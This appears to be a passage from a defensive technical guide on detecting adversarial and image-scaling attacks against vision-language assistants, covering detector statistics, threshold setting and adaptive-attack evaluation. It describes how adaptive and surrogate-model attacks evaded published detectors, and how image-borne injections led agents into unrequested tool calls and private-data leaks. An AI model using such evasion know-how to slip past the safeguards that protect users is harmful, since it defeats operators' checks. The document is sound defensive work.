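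### Why near-perfect detection is a strong claim

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that rejecting a suspicious image and classifying it correctly are more closely related than they appear. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the clean image correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered image within distance ε.

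Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the suspect image. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within distance ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds when the attacker has moved the image by no more than ε/2, because the clean original is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find another image instead, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer for it must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

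The resulting classifier is impractical because it must search an enormous number of images. Tramèr argues, but does not prove, that it would still be a breakthrough, because it needs no extra training data and a lack of data seems to limit current robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an inefficient detector robust at ε.

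Under the theorem, a detector's robust accuracy is at least 100 per cent minus the sum of its false-positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Tramèr used this calculation to check the claims for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. The main reason is that most of the studies tested fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every possible attack.

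The spectral detectors of Lorenz and colleagues were not among the 14 detectors checked, but the same check applies if half the images in their test sets were clean. On ImageNet, their feature-map version missed about 1 per cent of attacks at 8 grey levels and flagged about 5 per cent of clean images, and the classifier's accuracy was 78 per cent. If these rates held for every attack, they would imply that a classifier with about 71 per cent robust accuracy at 4 grey levels is possible, while the best in Croce and colleagues' ranking has 59.7 per cent. The detector more likely recognises AutoAttack but not every perturbation of 8 grey levels.

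The version that uses only the image implies just 48 per cent, because it flags 29 per cent of clean images. It passes the check, but that doesn't show it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

The theorem doesn't give the same reason to doubt good results for image-scaling attacks. A test for their peaks is meant to catch changes to the pixels that a particular resizer reads, not every small change to an image. Those changes can be large, and the correct picture is often easy to recover from the neighbouring pixels, so a classifier that withstands these attacks wouldn't be a breakthrough.

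It doesn't apply to watermark detection either. A watermark detector has to recognise a pattern that its designers chose, whether or not the pattern affects a model's answer. Doing this accurately doesn't imply an ability to classify every nearby image correctly.

### When to detect, prevent or do both

Prevention is better when a simple change removes the cause. An operator who controls the resizer should use area scaling even if a spectral test catches most scaling attacks, because the test can miss small triggers and an adaptive attacker can evade it. Prevention also helps when there is no time to review alarms.

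Detection is necessary when the operator needs to know what is in the file. Someone who publishes training images can't control how others will resize them, so safe resizing on the publisher's own computers doesn't protect those users. An investigator may also want to find out who supplied an altered image, and a defence that repairs the image without reporting it gives them no reason to look. Detection is also necessary for finding watermarks, because there may be no attack for a defence to prevent.

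A deployed assistant usually needs both detection and a robustness defence, with detection first. The system can run the spectral and watermark tests on the original file, then safely resize a copy for the model. A clean-pixel filter can do both jobs at once, since the model can receive the repaired image while the difference between that image and the original serves as the detection score.

Detection doesn't protect anyone if the model answers before anyone responds to the alarm. The operator should decide beforehand whether to respond to an alarm by blocking the image, requesting another copy or letting the model answer without access to tools. Blocking is hard to justify if most alarms are false alarms caused by brickwork or JPEG compression, but temporarily removing access to tools does less harm to a user with a harmless photograph.

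Limits on an agent's actions are useful even when every detector and filter fails. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the user's questions didn't require any tool, yet the attack still succeeded 46 per cent of the time when a prompt told GPT-5.5 to call tools only at the user's request. Software outside the model could have blocked all of these tool calls by making tools available only when the user's typed request needed them. For tasks that do need a tool, the confirmation that Trail of Bits recommends should show the user the exact action, including the recipient and the data to be sent. Text in an image should never change the agent's permissions.

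Even with these limits, a hidden perturbation can make the model misdescribe a photograph, and an instruction in a document can make it reveal private information in its reply. An agent that reads untrusted images should therefore receive only the private data its task requires.

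## Judging whether a detector works

How many alarms a detector raises, and how many of them are real, depends on how common manipulated images are and on what the clean images look like. An accuracy figure of 99 per cent is therefore not enough to predict either number, and operators have to measure the false-positive rate on their own images. Many published detection rates come from attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, so they may overstate how well it detects attacks designed to evade it.

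### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is manipulated, and a detector flags 99 per cent of manipulated images and 1 per cent of clean ones. In a million images, it would flag 99 of the 100 manipulated images and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be correct.

If π is the share of images that are manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

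$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million images | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

When manipulation is this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. If the detector caught just 70 per cent of manipulated images, the share of alarms that were real in the first row would fall only from 1.0 to 0.7 per cent.

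A detector that is useless for screening uploads can still be useful in an investigation, where manipulated images are more common. Among files from a suspected attacker, 1 image in 100 might be manipulated. About half the alarms would then be real, even at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

Operators rarely know the share of manipulated images, and they can't work it out by counting alarms. In the first example, the manipulated images raise the alarm rate from 1.0000 to 1.0098 per cent, an increase no larger than the chance variation in the false alarm rate. It is safer to do the calculation for several plausible shares.

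Accuracy and AUC don't provide the numbers this calculation needs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is too high for screening images when few are manipulated. In one test, the response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far had an AUC of 98.7 per cent and caught 93 per cent of attacks at that rate. If 1 image in 10,000 were manipulated, only about one alarm in 540 would be real. The detection rate at stricter thresholds can be estimated from the AUC by assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow two normal curves of equal width. This assumption correctly predicts the 93 per cent, and gives detection rates of about 79 per cent at 1 per cent false positives and only 28 per cent at 0.01 per cent. Real scores may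 depart from normal curves at the extremes, so an operator should measure these rates.

### Setting the threshold

The clean images used to set a detector's threshold should come from the source it will monitor, with the same cameras, file formats, image sizes and editing software. A public benchmark is a poor substitute because a detector's false-positive rate can be much higher on one photograph collection than on another, as PIP's was.

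The operator runs the detector on a set of clean images and sets the threshold so that it flags only the permitted share of them. The operator then runs the detector on a second set of clean images, not used to choose the threshold, and reports the false-positive rate on that set.

With few images, the two rates can differ considerably. In experiments by Quiring and colleagues, thresholds set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate gave average rates of 0 to 1.8 per cent on new clean images, depending on the test. Chance alone can cause much of this spread. If the threshold is the third-highest of 292 clean scores, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.3 and 2.1 per cent nine times in ten.

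Some images from the actual source may already be manipulated. If 1 in 10,000 is, a set of 30,000 supposedly clean images contains about three. If these have the highest scores, they raise the threshold, and the detector misses similar images. The operator should therefore examine the highest-scoring images before fixing the threshold, but remove only those confirmed to be manipulated. Removing every image that looks odd would make the false-positive rate seem lower than it is.

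An average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of image. If 1 per cent of uploads are scanned pages and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of them, scans alone add 1,000 false alarms per million uploads. A separate threshold for scans may solve this.

The threshold needs rechecking whenever the source of the images changes. A sudden rise in alarms is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 clean images should raise about 10 alarms, and chance would produce 25 or more in only about one in 20,000 such batches. The cause of a rise is as likely to be new camera software as an attack.

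### How many clean images a claim needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent clean images is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

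If a detector raises no false alarms on about 292 clean images, the number in Quiring and colleagues' study, the result supports only a claim that its false-alarm rate is below about 1 per cent. To support a claim of 0.01 per cent, it would have to raise no false alarms on about 30,000 clean images. If it raised any, the test would need more images.

| False alarms in the test | Clean images needed to show a rate below 1% | Clean images needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
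|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 105,000 |

Zhao and colleagues found no false alarms among 70 clean images in their main test of ScaleGuard and none among 40 in the test with a retrained attack. They describe the result as an observed count, not a guarantee. The two results are compatible with true false-alarm rates of up to 4.2 per cent and 7.2 per cent respectively. The samples can't simply be added together, because the scene descriptions in the second test also appeared in the first.

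The formula assumes the images are independent. Three hundred frames from one video, or 300 crops from ten photographs, share a camera, compression and textures, so they provide much less evidence than 300 separate photographs.

Detection rates have sampling errors too. ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images before the retraining and 11 of 40 after it, which gives 95 per cent ranges of about 29 to 52 per cent and 16 to 43 per cent. The ranges overlap so much that the apparent drop may be due to chance.

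### Running several tests on each image

Each additional test is another chance to flag a clean image by mistake. If K independent tests each have a false-positive rate of a, the probability that at least one of them flags a clean image is 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ. Twenty tests at 1 per cent each would together flag about 18 per cent of clean images. Each colour channel, block size and possible output size checked counts as a separate test unless the threshold already allows for it.

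In Quiring and colleagues' results for small triggers, allowing any one test to raise the alarm gave a false-positive rate of 2.00 per cent with two tests, 3.17 with three and 4.88 with four. These rates are the exact sums of the tests' individual rates, so no two tests falsely flagged the same image. Adding the third and fourth tests raised the detection rate only from 86 to 87 per cent.

The simplest correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. It works even if the tests are related, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. But verifying the stricter thresholds takes many clean images. For an overall rate of 0.01 per cent across 20 tests, each test can have a rate of only 0.0005 per cent, and confirming that takes about 600,000 clean images.

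Combining the tests into one score requires fewer clean images. The operator uses one set of clean images to put the scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The highest scaled score becomes the image's overall score, and the operator sets its threshold on a second set of clean images. About 30,000 images are then enough for a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, and the threshold already accounts for any overlap between tests.

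Designers face a related problem when they try many settings and report the one that did best on the test images, as Zhong and colleagues did with the weights in DE-FIVE. The chosen setting partly fits chance features of those images. To get a fair result, designers need to fix every setting and then test the detector on new images.

### What the test should include

A detector needs to be tested on attacks that played no part in its calibration, as well as on new images. In one of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments, training on PGD instead of Flow lowered the AUC on Flow images from 99.8 to 90.1 per cent. If the scores of clean and attacked images each follow a normal curve, that drop would cut the detection rate at 1 per cent false positives from about 95 to 31 per cent.

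The tester should compress and resize clean and manipulated images in the same way, matching the processing used in deployment. Otherwise, the detector may learn to recognise the processing instead of the manipulation. Recording whether each attack still works afterwards is also useful, because missing an attack that compression has already disabled does little harm to a deployed assistant, though it matters to someone investigating where the file came from.

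The clean images should include harmless grid patterns, such as JPEG blocks, cloth, photographs of screens and dither from editing software. A set containing only such images is useful for finding weaknesses, but the detector's false-positive rate on it should be reported separately, because these images are less common among ordinary uploads.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), this attack has to come after the designers have completely specified the defence. If they then change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt to the new version.

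When a test includes several attacks, the same paper recommends counting the most successful attack on each image instead of averaging over attacks. For example, a detector might catch 80 per cent of images under each of five attacks. If each attack gets past it on a different fifth of the images, an attacker who can try all five succeeds on every image, although the average detection rate is 80 per cent.

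A buyer should also be able to run the detector on images the supplier has never seen. After deployment, the operator can keep testing it by adding images known to be manipulated to the incoming ones. If the detector catches 300 out of 300 such images, its miss rate for that kind of manipulation is probably below 1 per cent.

### The record against adaptive attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. The ten included the detector of Metzen and colleagues, which reads a classifier's inner layers. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. One type of detector, a second neural network trained to recognise attacked images, caught 70 per cent of attacks only by also flagging 40 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images.

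The strongest of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether its answers agreed. It still caught 60 per cent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, but a second version of the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had to be about five times as large as it would have without the detector, but people still couldn't see it. If the evaluation had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

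Keeping the detector secret provided limited protection. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the detector on different data and designed images to evade the copy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, those images also evaded the real detector 90 per cent of the time.

Defences that try to keep the classifier's answer correct followed the same pattern. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, and adaptive attacks defeated all seven at least partly.

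Designers responded by testing their own defences more severely. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that designers tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences, including some detectors and one based on a sparse Fourier transform. The designers had already tested almost all of these against adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every one and found that most added no robustness.

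Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to represent different ideas, so they weren't a random sample. But they chose them before knowing the results and reported every case. Their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried and needed no new techniques. They conclude that such a test can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. A supplier's statement that a detector "passed adaptive testing" is therefore of little value without a description of who attacked it, how much they knew and how long they tried.

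### Whether recent detectors face this test

Some detectors from 2025 and 2026, including response profiles, GeoDetect and ScaleGuard, were tested against attacks adapted to them, but others were not. On CIFAR-10, response profiles had an average AUC above 99 per cent on the ordinary versions of three attacks, but 79 per cent on the adapted versions. If the scores again follow two normal curves, a detector with an AUC of 79 per cent would catch only about 12 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

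Other evaluations use attacks that predate the detector. *VALD* (2026), which proposes a multi-stage detector for vision-language models, reports results for three published attacks in their standard form, using 1,000 test images from COCO. One of the attacks uses cropping to withstand common defences, so it is a harder test than plain noise, but its designers didn't build it to evade VALD. Zhong and colleagues' main example for DE-FIVE is an unskilled attacker who makes the image with an automatic tool. Corbino also tested the gradient-energy score only on ordinary attacks.

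All available adaptive test results come from the detectors' own designers. Tramèr and colleagues found that such tests had been too weak in all thirteen of their cases, so it is safer to treat the figures as the best performance a buyer can expect against a determined attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, proven guarantees and the ability to work with large models.

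This record concerns adversarial perturbations, and it doesn't make every detector useless. A test that catches only careless attackers can still be worth running if it takes little compute and rarely flags clean images. For image-scaling attacks, the pixel comparisons are harder to evade than the spectral tests. But passing a test doesn't prove that an image is safe.

### What to do after an alarm

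The first step is to keep the original file exactly as it arrived, together with its source, the time of receipt and a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). All further work should use copies.

The next step is to repeat the test on separate parts of the image, without resizing them, to check whether the pattern is local and whether a frequency found in one half also appears in the other.

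A second kind of test can then remove many of the remaining false alarms. In the example with 10,100 alarms, suppose that a pixel comparison confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms. About 190 alarms remain, and 47 per cent of them are real. This improvement depends on the two tests giving false alarms on different images, so adding a second spectral test that reacts to the same cloth as the first helps little.

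The analyst should also look at the image as the model receives it, after the system's decoding, transparency handling and resizing. This is the most informative step for a suspected scaling attack, but an image that looks unchanged may still contain adversarial noise. For a suspected watermark, the official detector is a better check, if one is available.

The report should separate what the analyst measured from what they think caused it. For an 896×896 PNG file, the analyst might measure spectral peaks 40 times the mean noise power at multiples of 224 bins in both directions, and find that 2 of 3,000 clean images from the same source scored as high. They might attribute the peaks to an image-scaling attack on a model with 224-pixel inputs, because the image shows a different picture when shrunk to that size and lacks the additional peaks that JPEG blocks would produce. If the shrunken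 copy showed the same picture, the measurements would still be valid, but the report should give the cause as unknown.
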